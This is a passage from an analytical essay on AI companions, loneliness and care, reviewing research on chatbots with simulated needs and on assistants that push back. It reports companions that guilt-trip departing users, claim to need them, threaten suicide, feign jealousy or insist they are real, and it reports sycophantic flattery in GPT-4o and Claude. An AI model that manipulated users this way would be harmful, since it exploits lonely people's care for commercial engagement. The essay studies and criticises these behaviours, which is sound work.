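loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × use now

use later = c × use now + d × loneliness now

If b is above zero, people who use a companion more now tend to be lonelier later than others who were equally lonely to begin with. If d is above zero, lonelier people tend to increase their use. If both are above zero, loneliness and use could each increase the other. For example, Ruth would talk to the chatbot because she was lonely, see less of Helen as a result, and then have more reason to talk to the chatbot.

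Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

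The broader measure is more stable, so it is more reliable but slower to show a small change. The single question might show a real change sooner, or it might just be noisier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence is therefore better that loneliness leads to use than the reverse, though their study gives some reason to suspect both. Even this design can't rule out a third cause that arises between surveys.

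How much people use a companion may matter less than who they are. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and built a model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. In that model, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. If companions regularly displaced friends and left people lonely, one would expect at least some direct link. However, this too was a single survey, and it did not include people who had never used a companion or had given one up.

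### Teenagers and people who post about their companions

Adolescents probably have the most to lose if companions displace time with friends, but the trials by Fang and colleagues and by Guingrich and colleagues enrolled only adults, and most of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys and online posts. *The Loneliness Trap*, a blog post by "just a tourist", reports that about a third of the 1,060 American teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey described companions as being as satisfying as real friendships. This doesn't show whether those teenagers saw their friends any less.

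Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Some posters used companions to rehearse relationships and difficult conversations, while others described companions replacing people and disrupting their schoolwork and social lives. The posts don't establish which experience is more common, because the researchers searched for terms connected with attachment and overuse, and told the model that extracted quotations to prioritise dependence and distress. Teenagers who practised a conversation with a companion and then had it with a person also had little reason to write about it in a forum on chatbot addiction.

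*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which combined Reddit data with 18 interviews, found similarly mixed results. After people took up companions, their posts dealt more with relationships but also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Interviewees described both rehearsing social interactions and withdrawing from other people.

The kind of companion may also matter. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. Romantic partners were often associated with managing mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). But disruption of daily life, which includes damage to offline relationships, was more typical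 of coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

If AI companions disrupted relationships mainly by replacing a particular person, an AI boyfriend should disrupt them more than an AI coach does. Perhaps a coach takes up more of the day or gives advice that causes trouble at home, or people may look for a coach because their lives are already in disorder. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote and did not diagnose anybody. For the largest community, which discusses Character.AI, they kept only popular posts, which may favour dramatic stories.

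### Contact, loneliness and care

Even a clear answer about loneliness would not settle whether AI companions weaken users' capacity for care. A woman who nurses a husband with dementia may be very lonely and still give him a great deal of care.

The scales mainly measure what people receive. The social health scale in the Replika trial covers whether people would have the support they need in a crisis, and the loneliness scale covers whether they have anybody to talk to. Neither covers whether they would do the same for others. A companion could make its user a worse friend without changing these answers, at least until the friends began to drift away. It could also make someone a better friend without making them less lonely, for example by calming them before a difficult visit to a parent.

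Time with other people is a better measure, because somebody who never sees their friends has few chances to look after them. But an hour of contact can involve a lot of care or none. Ruth would lose less practice at caring by giving up an hour in a noisy bar than by giving up ten minutes on the phone with Helen. Researchers who record only hours would count the bar as the greater loss.

The texting trial came closest to measuring care because it examined whether students returned the support they received, but only within the assigned conversations. None of these studies included reports from participants' friends and relatives on whether the participants still called, listened and showed up. Those friends may also lose company. Students who texted each other both became less lonely on average, but a student who spent the same amount of time texting Sam left a classmate without a texting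 partner.

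## Whether a companion should seem to need its user

Li suspected that talking to Sam, the chatbot in the texting trial, left students lonely because they could never give anything back. A designer could respond by making the chatbot seem to have needs. Sam might say it had a bad day, ask for advice, or tell a student who stayed away that it missed them. This relates more directly to care than any other way of putting friction back into companions.

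### Real needs, play and pretence

A need is real if someone or something is worse off when it goes unmet. A machine can express a real need that belongs to something else. *PlantWhisperer* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks for a living plant, and the plant will die if the user ignores the chatbot's requests for water. A simulated need can be openly pretend, like a Tamagotchi's hunger. But a company can present a simulated need as real, for example by letting its chatbot tell users that it is alive and suffers when they leave.

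| Kind of need | Does meeting it exercise care? | Whom does it serve? | Can the user safely ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, such as a plant's thirst | Yes, and the result shows whether the help worked | Whoever has the need | No |
| Simulated in open play, such as a virtual pet's hunger | Perhaps, as a rehearsal | The player, and the company that sold the toy | Yes, though it may spoil the game |
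| Simulated but presented as real, such as a chatbot's fear of being left | Perhaps, but mostly by giving reassurance | Mainly the company, if it earns more from longer use | Yes, but the user may not believe so |

A user's beliefs can move a machine from one row to another. The girl who worried that her Nintendogs puppy would wait for her after she switched it off had stopped treating its needs as play, although nobody had told her that they were real.

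### The case for giving a machine needs

Much of the case for a companion with needs comes from a critique of robot pets, Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). Sparrow points out that people arrange their days around a pet's demands, and that this regular attention makes them care about the animal. Being needed can itself inspire love. A robot that never has to go out or see a vet is more convenient, but for the same reason it may never matter much to its owner. Manufacturers knew this, and some had already programmed their robots to sulk or demand attention. Sparrow doubts that manufacturers can make a pet both absorbing and undemanding.

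This fits Turkle's finding that people become attached to machines they nurture, and Zohar and colleagues' point that people value what they have worked on. A companion's regular demands also give its user some practice in responsibility, as the Tamagotchi's did.

In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of a chatbot called Vincent on 67 people, mostly students, over two weeks. One version led users through exercises in self-compassion, such as writing themselves a supportive message. The other told users about its own troubles, such as turning up late at an IP address, forgetting to pay for its server and receiving a third job rejection, and asked how to cheer it up. Self-compassion rose in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only in the group whose Vincent had asked for care. In TU/e's *How chatbots could train our mental condition*,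 Lee attributes this to users realising they were not the only ones with problems.

The result does not by itself show that the needy version worked better, since one group can reach statistical significance while the other narrowly misses it. It also concerns kindness to oneself, and nobody tested whether Vincent's users became kinder to other people. *Self-Care and Mental Health* (2026), a review of more than a decade of self-care technology, uses Vincent as its typical example of self-care through social interaction.

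Vincent's next line did not depend on what users had written, either, so the story would have continued in the same way whether Ruth gave it excellent advice or nonsense. Ruth found out whether her help to Helen was any good when she saw Helen's full fridge. Talking to Vincent would have let her practise taking an interest in someone's troubles, but not finding out whether she had helped. A modern language model could respond to her advice, which would make the practice more realistic.

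The study shows that a chatbot can ask for care without pretending to be alive. Its chatbot, Vincent, presented itself as a robot and described problems a robot might have, such as failing to pay a bill that it said would have taken 0.004 seconds to pay.

### Companions that ask for love

Commercial companions already express needs. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Some had used products built for romance, and others had used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

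Every morning, one woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. She swore that she did, but the chatbot still expressed disbelief. A male student told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his tiredness made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, as a good friend would, but the conversation had shifted from his exhaustion to the chatbot's professed fear of losing him.

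Some companions also started arguments. The woman whose companion doubted her love once role-played a student in his lecture, and the companion became obsessed with the male student sitting next to her. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her during quarrels, and she had to win him back, which quickly used up her free messages. She then had to pay for more.

In the worst case, a woman was dating a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. He called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he was not real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

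Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define these as interface features that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships", so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. An older example is confirmshaming, where a website words the button for refusing an offer so that the user feels bad about clicking it. If this account is right, the tactics should work best on considerate people, because someone who does not mind whether others are lonely can simply close the app.

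The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. It also does not establish that companies planned them. A language model that imitates a possessive lover from a novel may threaten suicide even if nobody instructed it to. The company did decide to charge for extra messages, but the interviews cannot show whether it designed the quarrels to sell those messages.

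### Replika users who felt responsible

An earlier study, *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 people had written on a Reddit forum for Replika users between 2017 and 2021. Many posters felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. The researchers call this role-taking, and argue that it distinguishes dependence on Replika from dependence on, say, social media, where users don't worry about the website's feelings.

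One user felt guilty for neglecting a Replika and pictured the Replika sitting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. A third said their Replika "began to cry" when told of the plan to delete it. They deleted it anyway and asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Others called their Replika "clingy" or "toxic", or compared it to an abusive partner.

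These people do not seem to have lost their capacity for care. They noticed what looked like distress, took responsibility for it and sometimes put it ahead of their own. They were caring for something that probably could not benefit from it, and some of them were already depressed or suicidal. The posts do not show whether they had less patience left for other people. Some users said Replika had improved their social skills.

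Being needed also had benefits. One user said they and their Replika helped each other get through the day, and several suicidal users said talking to Replika had helped them. More posts described negative experiences (218) than positive ones (144), but the researchers had searched for terms such as "depression" and "suicide", so this ratio is weak evidence about Replika users in general.

### What companions say when users leave

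*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured one form of neediness across six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for instance because it tried to make the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

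On five of the six apps, an average of 37% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all replies to goodbyes on the five apps, the chatbot said that leaving would hurt it. More often, it complained that the user was leaving too soon.

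To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie's answer varied at random, and people could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
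|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The companion claimed to need the user by saying, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average (d = 0.38), about a third of the extra time the hint produced. The paper's finding that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times also comes from the hint, which appealed to curiosity rather than care.

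Guilt did not explain why people stayed. Among those who wrote back after Jessie said it needed them, 54% answered politely and 21% objected. One participant told Jessie it had been "more than enough", while another wrote that it was going to "stop existing lol". De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play little part, because people rarely feel it towards someone they met 15 minutes ago. The Replika users who felt guilty had come to see the chatbot as a friend or partner. The experiment probably understates how well such pleas work on people with an established companion, though the researchers did not test this.

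Companies have a commercial reason to drop the crudest pleas, since people who read one were much more inclined to quit the app. They have less reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit. So market pressure may make companions less needy without making them easier to leave.

### What this means for the first premise

The first premise, that companions remove friction that human relationships contain, is too general. Some companions remove the effort of reaching someone but add emotional demands that few friends would make. Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved", but users of Replika and similar products have encountered demands, jealousy, quarrels and even an AI boyfriend that stopped speaking to them.

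But these demands are a poor substitute for a friend's needs. Helen needed a lift to the hospital because her mother was ill, and that need was met once Ruth had driven her there. The companions mostly asked for more of the user's time or love, and no amount of reassurance ended the requests. Users had little need to be attentive, because the chatbot told them what to give it, or competent, because the answer was nearly always to stay and say something loving. Chen and Hiniker worry that young people will learn distorted ideas of what a healthy relationship is like. One participant placated her jealous companion by calling her real-life boyfriend her best friend, and someone who learns to calm a partner this way is practising appeasement.

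Adding needs to a companion would not by itself answer the argument that easy companions weaken care. It also matters what the need is for and whether the user can find out if their help has worked.

### Sparrow's deception objection

Even a gentle simulated need may be wrong if it works by deceiving people. Sparrow's argument about robot pets for lonely old people is roughly as follows.

1. A robot pet imitates feelings but has no experiences.
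2. Love and friendship improve a person's life only if they are directed at a suitable object, and something without experiences is not one.
3. To gain from a robot what people gain from a real pet, its owner must believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world as it is.
5. It is wrong to build something with the intention, or the foreseeable result, of drawing people into such a delusion.

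He concludes that it is wrong to make robots to serve as companions in this way. He has no objection to a robot that someone enjoys as a toy, like a video game or a spinning top.

Sparrow claims only that robots will lack experiences for the foreseeable future, and accepts that his argument would no longer hold if one ever acquired a real personality. He supports the second premise with a thought experiment about grandparents in a drab nursing home. A machine convinces them they are going to balls and skiing downhill. They are delighted, but Sparrow expects most people to find this an unacceptable response to their isolation, even if the grandparents choose it. Someone who thinks only the quality of experience matters will disagree. A robot seal that soothes a woman for an hour before her daughter visits also replaces much less of her life than the machine does.

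The duty to avoid delusion carries little weight on its own, because Sparrow admits that some self-deception is useful. He calls an owner who finds happiness this way foolish rather than unethical, and directs his moral criticism at the makers. Sony's publicity described AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and Luka told users that Replika "genuinely cares about you".

### Whether users can knowingly play along

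The third premise is the most vulnerable, because people can have strong feelings about things they know to be unreal. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* argues that affection for robot pets resembles the feelings people have for characters in novels, and need not be sentimental. In a similar reply described by Lancaster University, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares bonds with robots to children's bonds with dolls and teddy bears. According to media equation theory, people attribute agency to machines while fully aware that they are machines (Monti, 2026). *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that people formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

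If so, affection for a machine does not prove that its owner is deluded, and a user who gives Vincent advice about its server bill has made no mistake. But a user's feelings can go beyond the game even when they know the companion is artificial. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". Some of the Replika users who felt guilty also knew that Replika was software.

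The comparison with fiction also fails when a companion makes demands. A reader may weep for Anna Karenina, but the novel does not change when the reader puts it down. A companion can respond to a user's goodbye by pleading with her by name. Play also depends on a shared understanding that it is play, and some companions deny that it is. One told a participant that its existence was "simply the truth".

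A companion's plea can work without deceiving the user. The participants who chatted with Jessie knew it was an AI, yet many stayed to say goodbye nicely. Reminding users that they are talking to software might therefore answer Sparrow's objection without stopping the manipulation.

### If a system did have needs

The opposite mistake would be to hide needs that exist. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that artificial beings should prompt emotional reactions that fit their capacities and moral status. They explain that a design can provoke more or less feeling than the system warrants, or the wrong kind of feeling.

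Suppose a future companion suffered when users insulted it, but its maker had trained it to always answer cheerfully. Ruth could hurt it every evening without knowing. If habits formed with machines carry over to people, she might also learn that someone who does not complain needs nothing, and so be slower to hear the strain in Helen's voice. In Chiang's story, owners treat digients in much the same way when they reset or suspend them for being difficult.

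This danger is hypothetical for now, but chatbots already make false pleas. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* reports that experts generally agree current chatbots are not meaningfully sentient, but warns that systems whose status is open to reasonable dispute could arrive soon. False pleas could make hidden needs harder to deal with later, because people who have learned to answer a chatbot's distress with "lol" may do the same when a future system has reason to be distressed.

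*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a designer can match emotions to a system's moral status only if somebody can assess that status with reasonable confidence. Where nobody can, it advises against interfaces that encourage users to infer sentience from the system's humanlike behaviour or its claims about itself. This seems right while such claims are poor evidence either way. But training every chatbot to deny having needs would be a mistake if other evidence began to suggest that some had them.

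### Feeding a pet and begging a user to stay

A Tamagotchi stops asking for food once its hearts are full, so its owner can put it down until it is hungry again. An AI boyfriend who keeps asking whether he is loved never reaches that point. Bandai made its money when it sold the toy, but a company that sells extra messages or advertising can earn more each time a user stays to comfort its chatbot. A virtual pet also gets hungry on its own schedule, while the companions in the farewell study made their appeals just as the user was leaving.

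Even open play can disrupt a school day when a toy beeps, or upset a child when the toy dies. But parents can explain that it is a game, and nothing the toy does will contradict them. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) argues that designers should not push users to treat a chatbot as a real moral partner, because it cannot return recognition or respect. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that users be able to reset the relationship or delete its memories without guilt. Chen and Hiniker add that a companion could accept a break-up gracefully and stop ending every message with a question.

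A companion could meet all these conditions and still simulate needs. It might ask Ruth to help plan its imaginary holiday, thank her, and then be away for a week. A company that earns money from every hour of conversation has little reason to build that, so whether it does is a fair test of whether the simulated need serves the user or the company. Designers could also leave out simulated needs and direct users' attention to real ones, as the chatbot that speaks for a plant does. If Ruth has mentioned that Helen's mother is in hospital, her companion could ask whether she has rung Helen this week.

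## Whether an assistant should disagree, refuse and set limits

A companion that asks Ruth whether she has rung Helen this week goes beyond what Ruth asked for, as a friend might, without claiming to need anything itself. This kind of pushback is another way of putting friction back into AI, and plain assistants can do it as well as companions with names and faces.

### Five forms of pushback

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that Owen has cancelled three dinners, that she has told all their friends he is selfish, and that he has found out. The assistant could push back in at least five ways.

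| Form | Example reply | Friction it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | "He let you down, but I think telling everyone was unfair to him." | Disagreement |
| Asking about the other side | "Do you know why he cancelled? How do you think he felt when he heard?" | Another person's needs, and mild disagreement |
| Refusing to take part | "I won't write a post calling him a liar. I can help you tell him how angry you are." | Disagreement, and a small consequence |
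| Setting limits | "We've gone over this for an hour, so let's leave it until tomorrow." Or, after a string of insults: "I'm ending this conversation here." | The effort of access, or a consequence |
| Pointing towards people | "Helen knows you both. Have you asked her what she thinks?" | None directly, but Helen brings all four |

Asking about Owen may do the most to support Ruth's capacity for care, because it draws her attention to someone who will benefit if she responds. A time limit probably does the least, because Ruth might ring Helen when the chatbot stops for the night, but she might also open a different app.

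None of the five requires the machine to claim needs or feelings. A librarian can make a shouting visitor leave because of the library's rules, without saying that the shouting hurt her. Similarly, in August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation if a user remains abusive after several attempts to redirect it, though not when someone may be in danger. Anthropic described this as a precaution in case its models have welfare, not as a way to improve users' behaviour. The consequence for users is also slight, because they can open a new conversation immediately, whereas Helen might stay cool towards Ruth for a month.

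Limits can also become a sales tactic, as with the user who spent her free messages winning back her AI boyfriend. A limit is more likely to serve users if they know beforehand what will trigger it and cannot get it lifted by paying or pleading.

### The argument for deliberate pushback

The case for building pushback into AI has its own premises:

1. Unless developers make a special effort, assistants push back too little.
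2. An assistant can tell, often enough, when pushback is warranted.
3. People who meet pushback will stay and take it in.
4. Taking it in makes them treat other people better.

An honest adviser is worth having even if the fourth premise is false, because Ruth may just want to know whether she was unfair. The fourth premise matters to anyone who hopes that pushback will protect people's capacity for care. Even if all four premises are true, users may object that a company has no right to correct them.

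### Whether assistants already push back enough

In February 2025 OpenAI's new guidelines asked its models to be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. But two months later the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

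Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a later account, the company admitted that the update had not only flattered users but had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A model that fuels Ruth's anger is in effect siding against Owen, even if it never mentions him.

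The episode supports the first premise, because a written aim did not stop the training signals from working against it. It also shows that a company will tolerate only so much flattery. OpenAI promised two remedies that may conflict. Giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction could favour frankness if people come to value it, while giving users more control over how ChatGPT behaves would let people who like flattery have more of it.

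In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude resisted users in fewer than 10% of conversations in which they sought support or advice, mostly for safety reasons such as dangerous dieting. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, since most people who ask for support have done nothing wrong. A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, is more informative because it measured sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, which were unusually high rates among the subjects it covered. So Claude gave way more often than usual when users were discussing a partner, friend or relative who was not there.

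In *Loneliness by Design*, Dwyer (2025) reviews research on loneliness and technology and argues that the cause is more fundamental than any one update. She concludes that companies design for retention and emotional predictability, so we should expect them to make companions without conflict. The review discusses companions, wellness apps and social media together and does not measure how much each contributes. But her account fits what happened with GPT-4o, and the first premise is the best supported of the four.

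### When a chatbot has grounds to disagree

A chatbot might disagree with a user because the user is wrong, or because its designers think disagreement is good for people. Only the first gives the user a reason to reconsider.

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) make the boldest case for the second kind. They suggest that rude, dismissive or confrontational systems might help people build resilience, set healthier boundaries with others and become more willing to question their own assumptions. They tried such systems on themselves and ran a design workshop with 17 participants.

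One system, Debbie Downer, harshly criticised every idea its user put to it. One researcher found it so useful for brainstorming that they kept using it at work. Another researcher typed in a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply that they had better things to do. They put down the phone and did something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept them typing but did not relieve the distress.

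The same experiments produced an AI that called giving up smoking "a stupid idea" and told the researcher they were probably not serious about it. All of the benefits went to the user, and learning to take insults calmly does not necessarily teach someone to notice when a friend is in trouble.

A critic that objects to everything also has the same weakness as a virtual pet that is always happy, because its reaction carries no information. The rule for updating on evidence makes this precise:

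odds that Ruth was wrong, after an objection = odds before × (chance of an objection if she was wrong ÷ chance of an objection if she was right)

Debbie Downer objects whatever Ruth did, so the fraction is 1 and Ruth's odds don't change. If an assistant instead objects in 60% of the cases where its user was wrong and 15% of those where the user was right, the fraction is 4. If Ruth began with even odds, an objection should then raise her estimate that she was wrong from 50% to 80%, and approval should lower it to 32%. An assistant that sometimes disagrees for good reason can therefore also reassure people in a way that a flatterer can't.

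The assistant has heard only Ruth's account. The chatbots Klem and Peters tested also heard one side at a time, which is how they could find both narrators of the same quarrel blameless. Training a model to find fault more often would not help if it then blamed both narrators. The assistant lacks information, so asking about Owen is often better than judging him. If Ruth learns that he has lost his job, she can revise her own opinion.

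Asking a user how someone else felt can do harm if that person is mistreating the user. A woman whose partner hits her should not have to consider his feelings, and a boy whose classmates bully him may hear the question as blame. An assistant has to look for signs of fear before it asks about the other person's point of view, and frightened people do not always say they are afraid.

### Positive friction

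Other designers want milder obstacles than a hostile chatbot. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests that some resistance can protect people who lack the knowledge or ability to question what an AI tells them. Dwyer, who attributes the paper to Chen and Schmidt, describes positive friction as small, intentional points of resistance that preserve the user's agency. For example, an assistant could offer to hold Ruth's angry message to Owen until the morning.

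Chen and Schmidt stress that such friction suits some people better than others, and that designers need ways to tell whether it is working. They focus mainly on biased systems and on users who rely on AI too readily. A pause that makes people check a chatbot's arithmetic may not make them any better at caring for their friends.

The largest study of friction with AI, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit. It analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A language model labelled the conversations, and 49.7% contained friction. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of conversations.

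This doesn't clearly support pushback by an assistant, because the researchers counted anything that slowed users down on the way to their goal as friction. The most common source, in 42% of cases, was a vague request that the model misunderstood. In the encouraging 81.5%, the user was pushing back against the model. The model also judged which outcomes were productive. The researchers had refined its instructions until it agreed with them, but on samples of only ten conversations per label.

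The study does show that an interruption need not ruin a conversation. Shao and colleagues connect this with research on workplace teams, in which disagreement about the task can improve the result under the right conditions, and members do better when they feel safe to dissent. But telling Ruth that she has been unkind is a criticism of her character, unlike a dispute about why a program crashes, so she may find it harder to welcome.

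### Whether people would listen

Companies fear that users will leave for a more agreeable product. They have some reason to, because users preferred sycophantic chatbots in short trials and objected to losing GPT-4o. OpenAI meant to retire that model in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but so many users protested that the company kept it available for another six months. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it in February 2026. By then, the model was also central to lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. Users may have loved its warmth or just been used to it, so their protests do not prove that they wanted flattery.

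A company could keep most of a chatbot's warmth. Tone made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a chatbot could probably tell Ruth gently that she was unfair without making the message less effective. The rudeness of antagonistic AI therefore seems unnecessary for this purpose.

Gentleness also helps to answer the objection that some people have already had too much conflict. Someone who has left a partner who criticised everything may hear even mild disagreement as the start of an attack, and may need a period of reliable kindness first. Cai and colleagues' three conditions for responsible antagonism apply here. Users should consent to it, the system should assess whether the moment and the user's mood are right, and a frame such as role-play should make clear what is happening. Under those conditions, such a person might even benefit from practising saying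 no to a difficult character who cannot retaliate.

A companion that sets limits by reminding users that it is only software may remove the comfort along with the risk. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes Luc LaFreniere, a psychologist at Skidmore College, who thinks that anything that shows users they are dealing with a robot "breaks the ability for people to benefit from empathy". If he is right, this is a reason to prefer disagreement and questions, which need no such reminder. But he may be overstating the point, since many people grow attached to companions they know are artificial.

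Refusals can also teach the wrong lesson. Shao and colleagues found a cluster of users who responded to friction by trying to get past refusals with urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure or claims of authority. If the assistant gives in, the user learns that persistence can overcome a refusal, which would be a bad lesson to carry over to people. An assistant should therefore refuse rarely and not give in when it does.

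### Whether pushback improves care for others

No trial has shown that a chatbot's pushback makes people care better for others. Cheng and colleagues came closest with their experiment on apology letters, but each letter concerned a single imagined dispute. The other relevant experiments tested encouragement rather than pushback.

The most promising of these appears in *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and well-being. College students discussed either good social interactions or breathing exercises with an AI agent. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day and responded faster in a conversation with a stranger two days later.

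*High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (West, Huston and colleagues, 2025) describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. The "AI" was an animated figure called Ellie, controlled by a hidden research assistant who followed a script. Before meeting her, students watched a three-minute video about either the benefits of connecting with strangers and acquaintances or the right way to breathe. Ellie then encouraged them to act on what they had seen and asked them to make if-then plans, which tie an action to a situation. One such plan might be "If I am waiting in a queue, I will talk to the person beside me."

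The students' behaviour in the laboratory is better evidence than their own reports, because students who had just promised to talk to more people might well say they had done so even if they hadn't. About 48 hours later, 300 of them each had a recorded ten-minute conversation with a stranger, who was in fact a trained member of the research team and did not know which video they had seen. Those in the social group asked more follow-up questions (questions that showed they wanted to learn more about what the other person had said). Asking more of these questions predicted a stronger sense of connection.

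Follow-up questions are closer to care than most outcomes measured in this field. When Helen sounds distracted, Ruth asks what is wrong, and everything she later does for Helen depends on that question. However, the effect did not appear in every kind of conversation. In their second study, which used small talk, West and colleagues found no evidence that a similar intervention made people listen better.

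The experiment can't separate Ellie's effect from that of the video or the if-then plans. Ellie was a puppet, but that matters little because a modern chatbot could easily follow her script. However, the script contained no disagreement, so the result supports only the last of the five forms, pointing people towards others. The experiment also concerned strangers and acquaintances, whereas most caring is for people one already knows.

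Vannoy and colleagues describe three other systems that worked on users' dealings with people:

- A chatbot called Sunny prompted its users to send friends messages of appreciation or gratitude. After ten days they had greater well-being and self-esteem than a comparison group. The review does not report how the friends felt.
- Another system suggested wording to people who were replying to someone in need of emotional support. Their replies became more empathetic than those of a control group, especially if they had struggled at first. But part of the improvement may have come from the suggested words.
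- A third gave groups of three feedback on listening and on sharing the work fairly. Their members contributed more equally afterwards, though they performed no better and felt no closer as a team.

The last two are the most relevant to pushback, because the AI gave people feedback on how they were treating someone else. On Vallor's account, moral skill requires both practice and feedback, and these systems give the feedback while the user does the practice. A chatbot that tells Ruth she was unfair to Owen offers less, because she gets no practice unless she then talks to him.

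### Whether pushback is paternalistic

An adult who opens an app for sympathy has not asked for moral instruction. If a company makes its companion disagree with her so that she becomes a better friend to other people, the company is being paternalistic, because it is interfering for her own good. It is also applying its own idea of friendship to a very large number of people.

Cai and colleagues argue that current chatbots are already paternalistic because developers steer users towards choices they consider ethical, partly to protect themselves from criticism. The claim about self-protection is plausible, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Cai and colleagues propose letting users opt in to antagonism, but the people who most need a frank adviser may be the least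 likely to choose one. Letting users choose in advance would partly solve this problem. Ruth, for example, could ask for frankness in a calm week and receive it during the next quarrel.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when a refusal protects someone other than the user. An assistant that refuses to write Ruth's post calling Owen a liar is protecting Owen, and people do not usually call it paternalistic to stop one person from harming another. Ruth can also still write the post herself. The charge is stronger against a time limit, which restricts Ruth for her own benefit, and against any plan to improve her character by arranging disagreements for her.

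The revised Model Spec of October 2026 tries to draw this line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's warning that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility and help them think, but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them go ahead.

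In Ruth's case, this would allow an assistant to disagree honestly, ask about Owen and suggest that she ring Helen, because all three leave the decision to her. It would not allow the assistant to quietly tone down her message, even if it expected her to regret the message later.

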